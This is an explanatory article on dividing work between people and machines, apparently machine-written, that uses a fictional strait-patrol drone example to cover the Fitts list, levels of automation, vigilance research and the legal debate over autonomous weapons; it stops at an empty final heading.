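# Dividing work between people and machines: tedious tasks, staffing, doctrine and armed autonomous systems

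## The decision, its terms and a working example

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a system's work go to people, which go to machines and which the two share. It is part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Engineers have had a written starting point for it since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people and machines each do better. Armed forces now face the question mostly with unmanned systems, which are vehicles or weapons with no person aboard, whether they are steered remotely or act by themselves. A navy that buys a patrol drone has to settle who flies it, who studies its pictures and, if it carries missiles, who decides to fire them.

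In this usage, a function is a piece of work the system must get done, described without saying who or what does it. "Find the vessels in the strait" is a function, but "The operator scans the video for vessels" is not, because it specifies that a person does the work.

### Who decides, and when

Several people decide how to divide work between humans and machines, years apart and with different powers. The designer determines what the machine can do. The force planner sets its manning, the number and kinds of people who operate, maintain and support it. The commander decides what it may do on a given day, within doctrine, an armed force's written guidance on how it fights, including who may decide what.

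A commander can only restrict what the designer made possible, not add to it. If the software releases a weapon only after an operator enters a code, the commander cannot order the aircraft to fire on its own. The planner can also weaken a commander's rule unintentionally. Suppose the commander requires a person to approve every attack, but the planner has supplied one operator for several aircraft at night. The rule still applies, but an operator who receives two requests at once may give neither much thought.

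Buyers settle much of this before any commander sees the machine. In a note for a March 2026 meeting, posted on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machine will interact, review the weapon's legality and run their assurance checks. The US directive on weapon autonomy requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for judgment over the use of force. Jeffrey Caton, in a 2015 paper for the U.S. Army War College, points out that testers, trainers and lawyers share this duty with engineers.

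None of these people can hand their responsibility to the machine along with the task. *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives an extreme example: states could easily automate the launch of nuclear weapons at fixed targets, but they hold back because they could not accept the consequences of a machine's error.

### The strait patrol

This fictional example, with invented numbers, illustrates the terms. A force uses four unmanned aircraft to watch a strait day and night. Together they detect about 1,000 vessels a day, of which about two matter, such as a boat laying mines or one carrying weapons to an enemy. The rest are ordinary tankers, ferries and fishing boats. The aircraft come in an unarmed version, which can watch and report, and an armed version, which can also attack a vessel.

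A thousand vessels a day is about one every minute and a half, while a vessel that matters appears on average once every twelve hours. If the vessels that matter turn up at random times, the chance that a watch of *t* hours contains none of them is e^(−*t*/12). A person on an eight-hour watch would look at about 330 vessels, with about a 51 per cent chance that none of them mattered.

The two versions share most of their functions, but their mistakes have different consequences. Misidentifying a fishing boat as a minelayer sends a patrol boat on a wasted trip if the aircraft is unarmed, but can kill the fishing crew if it is armed.

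### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation means that a machine carries out a defined function in conditions its designers foresaw. Autonomy means that a machine can choose its own actions, within set limits, in conditions they did not fully foresee. An article in Armed Forces Journal gives the air-launched cruise missile, which the US Air Force first deployed in 1982, as an example of automation. The missile flies a preprogrammed path and strikes at the end of it. The article divides autonomy into self-sufficiency (the machine can look after itself) and self-directedness (it can act without outside control). A patrol aircraft that holds its height and flies a fixed circuit over the strait is automated. If it leaves the circuit unprompted to look at a boat behaving oddly, it has some autonomy.

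The border between the two is not sharp, and Caton notes that no definition of autonomy for human-machine systems is universally accepted. He does find broad agreement that autonomy is a varying relationship between a system and its operator rather than a fixed property of the machine, and this matters more in practice than the exact wording of a definition.

Caton reports that the US Defense Department's rule of thumb was that an aircraft cannot be both autonomous and under remote control. His counterexample is an operator who steers the camera while the aircraft flies on autopilot. The rule forces a single label onto the whole aircraft, even though the machine controls the flight and a person controls the camera. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the patrol aircraft's functions are autonomous than whether the aircraft is. The armed version could take off, search the strait and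 land by itself and still leave firing to a person.

Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, summarise the work of a NATO group from seven countries on unmanned military vehicles. They argue that an aircraft needs autonomy so that it can complete its mission within its rules of engagement even if jamming or sunspots cut the radio link to its operator. As an example, they give the rule that the aircraft uses force only if the human operator authorises it. If the link failed, an armed patrol aircraft under that rule would therefore keep flying and searching but hold its fire.

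Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. The aircraft, for example, sends a picture of the suspect boat and waits. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody approves its actions, watches it or can intervene in time. These phrases, too, apply to functions, so on one flight an operator might be in the loop for firing, on the loop for choosing the route and out of the loop for the small corrections that keep the wings level.

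Writers use these terms differently. Draper and colleagues write that operators will always be in the loop "in some fashion", which covers any human involvement and is much looser than the sense given here. Supervision "on the loop" also requires enough time to intervene. If the armed aircraft fires two seconds after it picks a target, the person at the screen can only watch, and the human is out of the loop for that function, whatever the force calls the arrangement.

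"Unmanned" means only that the vehicle carries no crew. According to Armed Forces Journal, such an aircraft still needs several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground. The four patrol aircraft therefore need a sizeable staff.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

Engineers and armed forces commonly justify unmanned systems as a way to relieve people of dull, dirty or dangerous work. The phrase combines three separate reasons for giving a task to a machine. People do dull work badly because their attention fades, they suffer from dirty work, and they may be killed doing dangerous work.

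The reasons call for different remedies. Taking the person out of the vehicle is enough to remove the danger, even if that person still steers it by hand. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and captured its pilot, the United States stopped sending crews over Soviet territory. Between 1965 and 1971 it lost seven unmanned reconnaissance aircraft over China, and the losses drew little attention.

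Watching video of the strait is as tedious for an operator ashore as it would be for an observer in the aircraft. To reduce the tedium, either a machine must take over the watching or the force must relieve the watcher more often. During the Kosovo war of 1999, B-2 bomber crews flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia, and their commanders thought 40 hours would be the limit. A few years later, Predator drones were flying day-long missions over Afghanistan and Iraq. Their crews still did the watching, but they could work four-hour shifts in the United States because no one had to be aboard.

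Who does dirty work depends heavily on who judges the harm. From 1946 to 1948 American forces used unmanned aircraft to collect samples from the clouds of nuclear tests. The Air Force then decided that the risk to crews was manageable and gave the job to pilots in 60-pound lead suits instead. Some of those pilots later died, either trapped by the suits after a crash or from the long-term effects of radiation.

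Robotics researchers seldom define the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous". Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, examined 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that use it. Only 25 of them, or 2.7 per cent, define any of the three words, and only 80 name a particular job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. The paper draws its own definitions from the social sciences. Dangerous work causes injury or a risk of harm. Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral taint, so it covers more than contamination. Dull work is repetitive and gives workers little autonomy, meaning little say over their own work.

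That last definition concerns what the job is like for the person doing it, whereas the military argument concerns how well the person does it. Enjoying a job and doing it well don't always go together. A watchkeeper may hate every minute of a quiet night and still catch the minelayer.

Nakajima and colleagues also warn that outsiders misjudge which work is dull. For some women in India, walking miles for firewood is an important time for company and mutual support, though it looks like drudgery. The evidence on refuse collection is more mixed. In US government data, 57 per cent of collectors report continual repetitive motions and only 39 per cent say they are free to set their own tasks or priorities, but studies of the job find that collectors value its variety and the people they meet. Trucks that lift the bins mechanically spare collectors' backs but leave one driver alone in a cab with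 a joystick. Making a job safer can thus make it duller, and the strait patrol runs the same risk when it replaces an observer in the air with an operator at a screen.

### Autonomous weapons and the rules of war

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026). The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, similarly describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without such intervention. The GGE is the group of government experts that has worked on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members proceed by consensus.

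According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that whether a system fits that description depends on what it is capable of doing. The group considered proposals to base the test on a system's design purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. An armed patrol aircraft that can choose and attack boats by itself would therefore qualify even if its maker built it mainly for surveillance. It would also seem to qualify on days when the commander requires an operator to approve every shot, so the capabilities its designer gave it would matter more to its classification than the commander's orders.

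The chair also dealt with targets that people define in advance. The aircraft still fits the description if personnel tell it to attack any fast boat of a certain type and it works out which boats those are. The case is different if the personnel have themselves identified a particular formation of boats, because then people have determined the targets. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. No treaty yet defines the term. In November, states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

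The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already governs attacks with any weapon, and three of its rules bear on who or what chooses a target. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker may not proceed if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precaution, those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

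In the strait, distinction means telling the minelayer from the fishing boat. Draper and colleagues judged in 2006 that fighters who blend in with civilians make this very difficult for an autonomous machine. Sensors and software have improved enormously since then, but a fishing boat with mines under a tarpaulin still looks like a fishing boat. The ICRC raises a difficulty that would remain even if recognition were very good. The user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who sends out the armed aircraft in the morning would have to judge the proportionality of attacking a boat that has not yet left port.

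## Listing the functions and how far each could be automated

Before a force can divide the work of the strait patrol, it needs to list that work. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* (1983) describes a procedure that later guidance in the nuclear industry builds on. Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Operators in a reactor's control room, like those in a drone's ground station, never touch the machinery and see it only through instruments.

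The same research firm had earlier reviewed the histories of recent US military purchases. Defense Department rules already required designers to allocate functions, but the researchers found no case of designers doing this in an orderly way across a whole system. Engineers tended to automate whatever they could afford to, then built that choice into the hardware.

### The procedure, step by step

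Designers derive the functions from the mission. Pulliam and colleagues treat a function as a part of the process that delivers a definite intermediate product. To find the functions, designers consider each part of the plant in each operating state, including start-up, shutdown and failure, because a part may need different control in each. For the patrol, the states would include normal searching, handing over to the next aircraft, bad weather and a lost radio link. "Fly the route" may need a different division of work when the link is lost.

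Some functions can be set aside because there is no choice about who or what does them. A machine must do the work if conditions would harm a person, if the task exceeds human speed or ability, or if law or safety policy requires automation. A person must do it if law or a labour agreement requires it, if no workable automation exists, or if the function is a basic policy decision, such as whether to run the plant.

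Each time the team decides that a person or a machine must perform a function, it checks whether that party can. Suppose a rule requires an operator to approve every shot, but a fast boat leaves only three seconds to decide. No division of work between operator and machine solves this problem, so the force has to change the rule, give the aircraft longer-range sensors or drop the task.

A conference paper from the Commission and Idaho National Laboratory, *Function Allocation* (2025), reduces the first step of any allocation to two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, note that the answers are seldom both yes, so people and machines share most tasks. They also describe removing the need for a function, so that it doesn't have to be assigned to either.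 In many reactors, the nuclear reaction slows by itself as the core heats up, so neither an operator nor a control device has to stop a runaway. Similarly, a force that buys an unarmed patrol aircraft has no firing function to assign.

**Make a provisional allocation of the rest.** Pulliam and colleagues insist on two separate judgements for each function, because a task that people do badly is not always one that machines do well. Both sort objects by size perfectly well at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many competing values. Let *h* be the expected performance of a person and *m* that of a machine, each with a minimum acceptable value. The rules are then:

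- If only *h* reaches its minimum, a person does the work. If only *m* does, a machine does it.
- If neither does, the team redesigns the function or keeps it only as a last resort.
- If both do, the ratio *m*/*h* decides. A ratio well above 1 favours the machine and one well below 1 favours the person. Near 1, the team may choose on cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs.

The method supplies no numbers for the minimums or the ratio. Nobody can reliably measure *h* and *m* for a system that does not exist yet, so a small team of engineers and human-factors specialists has to estimate them. The team can also split a function, or give the crew some work that a machine would do equally well, as long as the work isn't trivial or demeaning. The crew is already present and paid, and the work helps them keep track of what the plant is doing.

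**The team then describes the resulting jobs.** It checks the functions assigned to people one at a time and then all together, for each operating state. An operator who can comfortably manage each of five tasks separately may still fail when a storm brings on all five at once. The check also covers shift length, crew size, training, cost and job satisfaction. Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation*, a practitioners' guide, adds variety, responsibility and interference between tasks.

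If a function fails the check, the team changes its boundary, engineering solution or allocation. Pulliam and colleagues want the team to be lenient in the first round, spending a few minutes on each function, and strict in the checking round.

The procedure is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. Its developers tested the checking half on the heating and ventilation controls of a hypothetical plant. That trial can show that a team can follow the steps, but not that plants designed this way run more safely. The field still relies largely on expert judgement. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed work published after 1983 and found that many of the methods remain qualitative and descriptive.

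### Three simple rules and how they fail

Designers in a hurry can use a single rule instead. Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* ("Function Allocation"), sets out three.

The first is to automate everything that can be automated and leave people the rest. The easy parts of a job are usually the easiest to automate, so people are left with the awkward ones. On the patrol, software would fly the aircraft and log the ferries, while the operator would handle the blurred images, the contradictory signals and the breakdowns. Nobody would have checked whether one person could do all the remaining tasks.

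The second rule is to assign each task to whichever is cheaper, the person or the machine. If employing a watchkeeper costs less than developing recognition software, a person looks at all 1,000 vessels a day, however monotonous that is. Inagaki compares the result to Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts on the assembly line in *Modern Times*. He also points out that when cost alone decides, one person's tasks may be unrelated, and people lose track of which tasks are theirs. An operator might assume that the software checks fuel on all four aircraft when it checks only two because the others have an older system that was too expensive to replace.

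The third rule, to choose the better performer, grew out of Fitts's 1951 list of human and machine strengths. It is the only one of the three that considers what people are good at, but it compares people and machines one task at a time. Inagaki imagines ten tasks that a person does better than a machine. The person can do one easily and perhaps two together, but as the third and fourth arrive, some go undone. A machine that does a task moderately well is then a better choice than an expert with no time for it. The comparison also ignores fatigue, so a person who outperforms the machine at the start of a watch may do worse than it six hours later.

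All three rules fix the division once and for all. Inagaki concludes that the question "who does what?" needs a third part: "and when?"

### Ten levels and four stages

Allocation is rarely all or nothing, so designers need a way to describe how people and machines share a function. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. An operator on the surface could steer every movement of an arm or leave some of the work to a computer. The scale runs from no help at all to no human involvement. In its later, widely used form the levels are:

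| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
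| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges this necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The person is in the loop up to level 5. At level 6 the person is on the loop if the veto period is long enough to use. At level 7, whether the person is still on the loop depends on whether the action can be undone. An operator who learns that the aircraft has turned north can turn it back, but may be unable to stop a missile it has already fired.

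The scale mainly describes who chooses and who acts. It has little to say about who gathered the information and interpreted it, although an operator who approves a recommendation may depend entirely on the machine for both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own degree of automation:

- **Acquiring information:** the aircraft's radar and camera pick up a boat.
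- **Analysing it:** software compares the boat's shape and course with those of known vessels.
- **Deciding:** someone or something chooses to follow the boat, report it or ignore it.
- **Acting:** the aircraft turns to follow, or the message goes out.

Two designs with the same level 5 rule for firing can differ greatly under this scheme. In one, the operator studies the video and reaches a view before the software makes a recommendation. In the other, the software finds the boat, labels it a minelayer and shows a single picture with an "approve" button. The operator has the same formal power in both, but in the second is far less likely to notice that the supposed minelayer is a fishing boat. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work.

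### The objection that levels mislead designers

The US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, rejected levels of autonomy as a design tool in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its supervisor work together. Levels also encourage people to assign a single level to a whole vehicle, although its functions differ and the right division of work changes during a mission. Because the levels are numbered, designers may treat a higher one as progress even if it doesn't benefit the mission.

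The board wanted designers to examine a system in three ways instead. They should ask which decisions belong to each person in the chain of command, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander. They should work out how the division of work should change between phases of the mission and when something goes wrong. And they should look for the drawbacks of each improvement, since a system tuned for expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise.

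Asking the first of these questions about the strait would show that software assigning all four aircraft to search areas takes work from the watch supervisor, and little or none from the operator of any one aircraft.

The objection is strong against giving a whole vehicle one number, but much weaker against rating each function and stage separately. Levels are also more practical than the board's framework for writing requirements that can be tested. A buyer can write "the aircraft shall not release a weapon until the operator enters a code" into a contract and test it on a range. A requirement to balance efficiency against resilience is much harder to test. Designers can use the board's questions to guide the design and levels to record what they decide.

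The setting matters as well as the function. Massie (2016), in *Autonomy and the Future Force*, an article by a Royal Air Force officer, sorts military tasks by whether they are mental or manual and by whether their surroundings are repetitive or new. He argues that the second distinction largely determines how much supervision a machine needs. An airliner's autopilot needs little in climb, cruise and descent. In a major war, he would give the same freedom to a Patriot air-defence battery watching an area already cleared for free fire. His argument is useful, though it rests on examples rather than measurements. People created much of the predictability in the Patriot case beforehand by clearing the area. A strait full of ferries and fishing boats lacks that predictability, however good the aircraft and its software are.

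### Allocation that shifts during operation

If the best division of work varies with the time and setting, a system can change it during operation. Engineers call this dynamic allocation. It is also called adaptive automation when the degree of automation changes with conditions such as the operator's workload or performance. For example, the patrol operator might identify most vessels on a quiet night, then let the software identify the routine ones when the fishing fleet leaves port in the morning.

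The difficult part is deciding who may trigger the shift. If only the operator can, authority is clear, but an overloaded operator has to notice the overload and find time to act on it. The machine could suggest a shift and wait for consent, but that adds another request to a busy screen. It could also make the shift automatically, which requires no effort from the operator but may leave them unsure who is now doing what.

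*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a study at North Carolina State University, set out to compare suggested and imposed shifts across four stages of information processing. It hypothesised that imposed shifts would suit analysis and decision-making, while acquiring information and carrying out actions would go better with partial human control. This hypothesis concerns performance and workload. It would be a poor guide to authority over weapons because it favours imposed shifts in decision-making, a stage where armed forces have strong reasons to keep a person.

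A trigger also has to be based on something measurable. Queue length is easy to measure, but fatigue is not, and the Usability Body of Knowledge lists whether a system can detect that its user is tired as a common problem. Dickerson and colleagues report that an evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance found it adequate for reviewing how adaptive systems monitor a plant and detect failures, but inadequate on how to configure such systems, what should trigger a shift and how operators' roles change.

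For the patrol, a workable trigger might be the number of unidentified vessels waiting for the operator. When more than six are waiting, the software takes over fishing boats with a known registration, and when fewer than two are waiting, it hands them back. The gap between the two numbers stops the work from switching back and forth every few minutes. The trigger must never move a function that the force has reserved for a person. If it covered firing, several suspicious boats approaching together would overload the operator and give the machine the decision to fire when a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

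### The strait patrol, function by function

The table applies the procedure to seven functions of the fictional patrol. An asterisk marks an entry fixed by necessity or by the force's own rules, and the other entries are provisional. Nobody is aboard, so sensors do all the sensing, and the first column shows who directs them or selects what they collect.

| Function | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act |
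|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the patrol area and order recall | Shared | Shared | Person* | Machine |
| 2. Fly the route | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 3. Avoid collisions in the air | Machine* | Machine* | Machine* | Machine* |
| 4. Find vessels | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 5. Identify vessels | Shared | Shared | Shared | Machine |
| 6. Report a suspect vessel | Machine | Shared | Person | Machine |
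| 7. Attack a vessel (armed version only) | Shared | Shared | Person* | Machine, after the operator's code* |

Seven of the 28 entries have a fixed assignment to either a person or the machine. Collision avoidance goes to the machine because a remote operator could respond too late. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 200 metres a second and the sensor on one detects the other at 1,000 metres, there are five seconds to avoid a collision, but in this example the satellite link and the operator's reaction together take six. The decision to start or end a patrol stays with a person because Pulliam and colleagues reserve this kind of basic policy control for people.

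The two fixed entries for attack are based on an assumed rule that an operator in this force must approve every shot. The rule also has to cover the last column, because the operator's decision means little if the weapon can be released without it. The attack row would change for a force with another rule.

Each row of the table shows how one function is shared, so the rows have to be read together to see the operator's whole job. One person may have to examine unclear vessels, judge which to report and, in the armed version, approve attacks. Suppose the software leaves 5 per cent of vessels unidentified, which is 50 a day or about two an hour, and each takes ten minutes to examine. This work takes up about 21 minutes of every hour. If the software leaves 20 per cent unidentified, it takes 83 minutes an hour, and the provisional allocation fails even before counting the time needed for reporting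 or approving attacks.

The team could add a second operator or let the software decide more cases alone. Relying on the software looks cheaper, but "shared" in row 5 means that no person looks at a vessel the software has cleared. If two vessels that matter appear each day and the software wrongly clears one in twenty of them, the patrol misses one every ten days on average. Setting the software to clear fewer vessels would reduce the misses but lengthen the operator's queue again, so the team cannot settle row 5 without deciding how many operators the force will pay for.

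## Comparing people and machines: why tedious, repetitive work goes to the machine

How to divide the work of identifying vessels in the strait depends partly on how well people and software each do it. Engineers cannot measure this before the system exists, so they rely on general knowledge of what people and machines are good at. Many still begin with Fitts's 1951 list.

### The Fitts list

The US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new air traffic control system and paid for a study of its human side. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out the conclusions of ten psychologists, himself included, who had visited control centres and manufacturers. They considered four possible systems. At one extreme, machines controlled all the traffic and people only built and maintained them. At the other, controllers kept most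 of the critical tasks and had better displays and computers to help. To choose sensibly, a planner needed to know what each party did better, and the psychologists summed this up in eleven statements:

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing very faint lights and sounds | Reacting fast to a control signal, and exerting a lot of force evenly and accurately |
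| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Doing routine work that repeats itself |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

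Measurements supported some of the statements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been flying blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner. For repetitive work, the psychologists gave reasons but no figures. They said machines make fewer errors, respond faster and more uniformly, and don't become bored or inattentive.

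The psychologists warned that some of their answers were little better than informed opinion and that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. They also said that a planner must weigh several matters the list leaves out, including cost, training, maintenance and how long a person can stay in the job. Many controllers had told them that fifteen years was a long career.

### A defence of the list and Jordan's objection

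Designers kept using the list despite these warnings. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. They explain its survival by treating it as a scientific theory. In their view, it has plausible assumptions, agrees with what psychologists know, is simple and easy to understand, describes existing systems well and is general enough to cover new ones. It captures the regularity that designers automate a function when a machine outperforms a person and otherwise do not. In aviation, for example, machines mostly collect data and hold the aircraft steady, while people diagnose problems and plan.

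This defence covers only what designers usually do, not what they should do. De Winter and Dodou accept this limit, saying that the list's purpose as a theory is to explain decisions already made. They support their claim that the list fits those decisions with examples, rather than a count of systems that followed it and systems that did not. They also quote Fitts himself as saying in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and that the effort was "trivial and somewhat misleading".

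Nehemiah Jordan attacked the comparison itself in 1963. He accepted the facts in such lists but objected that an engineer can compare a person with a machine only by describing both in the same terms, such as reaction time, force or storage, and those terms suit machines. Once someone has described a human task that exactly, an engineer can build a machine to do it, usually better. The comparison therefore always leads to replacing the person, and people keep only the tasks that nobody has described, whether or not they do them well. Jordan concluded that people and machines complement each other and that designers should stop treating them as rivals for the same work.

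de Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgment and improvisation, that it never reduces to mechanical terms. They add that calling people and machines complementary does not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. Both replies have force, but machine learning has weakened the one about human abilities. An engineer no longer has to describe how a person recognises a fishing boat. It is enough to train software on thousands of labelled pictures, and the engineer may never learn how the person did it. Jordan thought exact description led to replacement. Replacement can now happen without the description, so a human ability is no longer safe from automation just because nobody can explain it.

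### Why people miss rare signals

During the Second World War, airborne radar operators in Britain's Royal Air Force were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the laboratory version of the job that he built. Volunteers watched a black pointer move round a blank clock face in small, equal steps for two hours. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to respond.

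Mackworth published the results in 1948. Detection of rare signals fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* adds that even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for so long without making mistakes.

The test was much busier than a real watch. Mackworth's pointer made a double jump about once every two and a half minutes, whereas a vessel that matters appears in the strait about once every twelve hours. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the operator ashore would probably do worse than Mackworth's volunteers.

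A historical review, *The vigilance decrement*, shows similar falling curves from three other laboratories, at about 30 signals an hour. In one study, people also became slower to respond during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, and an interruption after 40 minutes brought an improvement. Short watches with breaks therefore help, but they require more people.

A watcher can miss a signal for two quite different reasons, and signal detection theory, a standard tool in this research, separates them. Let *H* be the share of real targets that the watcher reports and *F* the share of harmless objects reported by mistake. The theory converts each share into a *z*-score, its position on a normal curve measured in standard deviations from the middle. It then calculates:

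- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which measures how well the watcher tells targets from harmless objects;
- the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which measures how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting anything.

Suppose the patrol operator starts the watch by reporting 84 per cent of suspect boats and 16 per cent of harmless ones. Six hours later the figures are 50 per cent and 2.3 per cent. Sensitivity is 2 both times, so the operator can tell the boats apart as well as before. But the criterion has risen from 0 to 1, which means the operator has become more reluctant to report.

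Some of that reluctance is rational. Only one vessel in 500 is suspect, so a watcher who considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad should report a boat only if the evidence is at least 499 times as likely to come from a suspect boat as from a harmless one. If missing a minelayer is 499 times as bad as a wasted trip, the required ratio falls to 1. A supervisor can therefore correct an overly strict criterion by explaining how serious a miss is or by inserting practice targets into the video. Neither will do much for an operator who needs relief because fatigue has reduced their sensitivity.

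Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that people can sustain focused attention for at most about 20 to 30 minutes. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), she and her colleagues had volunteers supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software did most of the work and needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the session.

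Distraction did not always ruin performance. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the runner-up, who scored only 1 per cent lower, was distracted for almost a third of the session. That participant looked back at the screen often enough to help the software when required. This strategy suits a job in which requests arrive fairly regularly and wait for an answer. It is riskier in the strait, where a minelayer may cross the screen while the operator is looking at a phone.

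Similar work exists outside combat, and it can be both boring and exhausting. Network security analysts, for example, examine alerts from software that flags unusual traffic, and most of the alerts are false alarms. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, the task is monotonous but demands a high level of attention for long periods.

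### Why repetition suits machines

Repetitive tasks wear down a person's attention, but they are easier to automate because an engineer can work out the rules once and use them indefinitely. Cummings sorts tasks into those that rely on practised skill, rules, reasoning from knowledge, and expertise. She considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation, provided that the sensors are reliable and there is little uncertainty. Keeping an aircraft at a set height and heading is an example, because the machine can measure each error and correct it at once. Driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that engineers have had to program in some variation, because the trucks otherwise wear ruts that make the road difficult for human drivers.

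Software is also cheap to copy. A program that recognises ferries can run on all four patrol aircraft for little more than it costs to run on one, whereas a second watchkeeper costs as much as the first. The saving grows with the number of repetitions, so a task done a thousand times a day justifies a development cost that a yearly task does not.

A program does not tire, so in the same conditions it makes mistakes at the same rate in the eighth hour as in the first, and a planner can allow for them. If it regularly mistakes one type of ferry for a warship, engineers can find the fault and correct it in every copy. But copies share their faults, so if one misidentifies an unfamiliar boat, the others will too when given the same picture. Two human operators may disagree about the boat and look again.

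Repetitive work also provides cases for testing a program. If the program handles *n* independent cases without a mistake, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. In 30 days the patrol sees roughly 30,000 ordinary vessels. If the software flags none of them, the force can be confident that the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000.

The same month contains only about 60 of the vessels that justify the patrol, so evidence of how well the software catches them builds up more slowly than evidence about routine traffic. If the software catches all 60, the force can conclude only that it misses fewer than one in 20. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take 300 such vessels without a miss, or about 150 days, and someone would have to establish what each vessel was doing.

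Economists reached a similar view of repetitive work by studying jobs. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. They argue that computers replace people in routine mental and manual tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, and make people more productive at solving problems and at complex communication. In US data from 1960 to 1998, the spread of computers was associated with less labour in routine tasks and more in non-routine mental ones.

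The economists' definition depends on whether a task can be reduced to rules, not on whether it is boring. Two of their examples of tasks that most adults find easy but nobody could reduce to rules were driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Machines now do both, largely because engineers train them on examples. The economists' data still describe those decades, but a machine no longer needs explicit rules to take over a task.

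### What workers want to hand over

Workers' wishes are a separate reason to automate tedious tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The workers favoured automation for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Their most common reason, given in 69.4 per cent of these cases, was that it would free time for more valuable work. They cited repetitiveness in 46.6 per cent.

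Workers did not express a clear wish to automate most tasks, and even for the tasks they did want automated, repetitiveness was not the leading reason. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the machine. The survey covered computer-based tasks in civilian jobs and measured workers' wishes rather than results. It does not show how drone operators would answer, but a force could ask its own operators the same questions before assuming it knows which parts of the watch they want automated.

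### Where the rule fails

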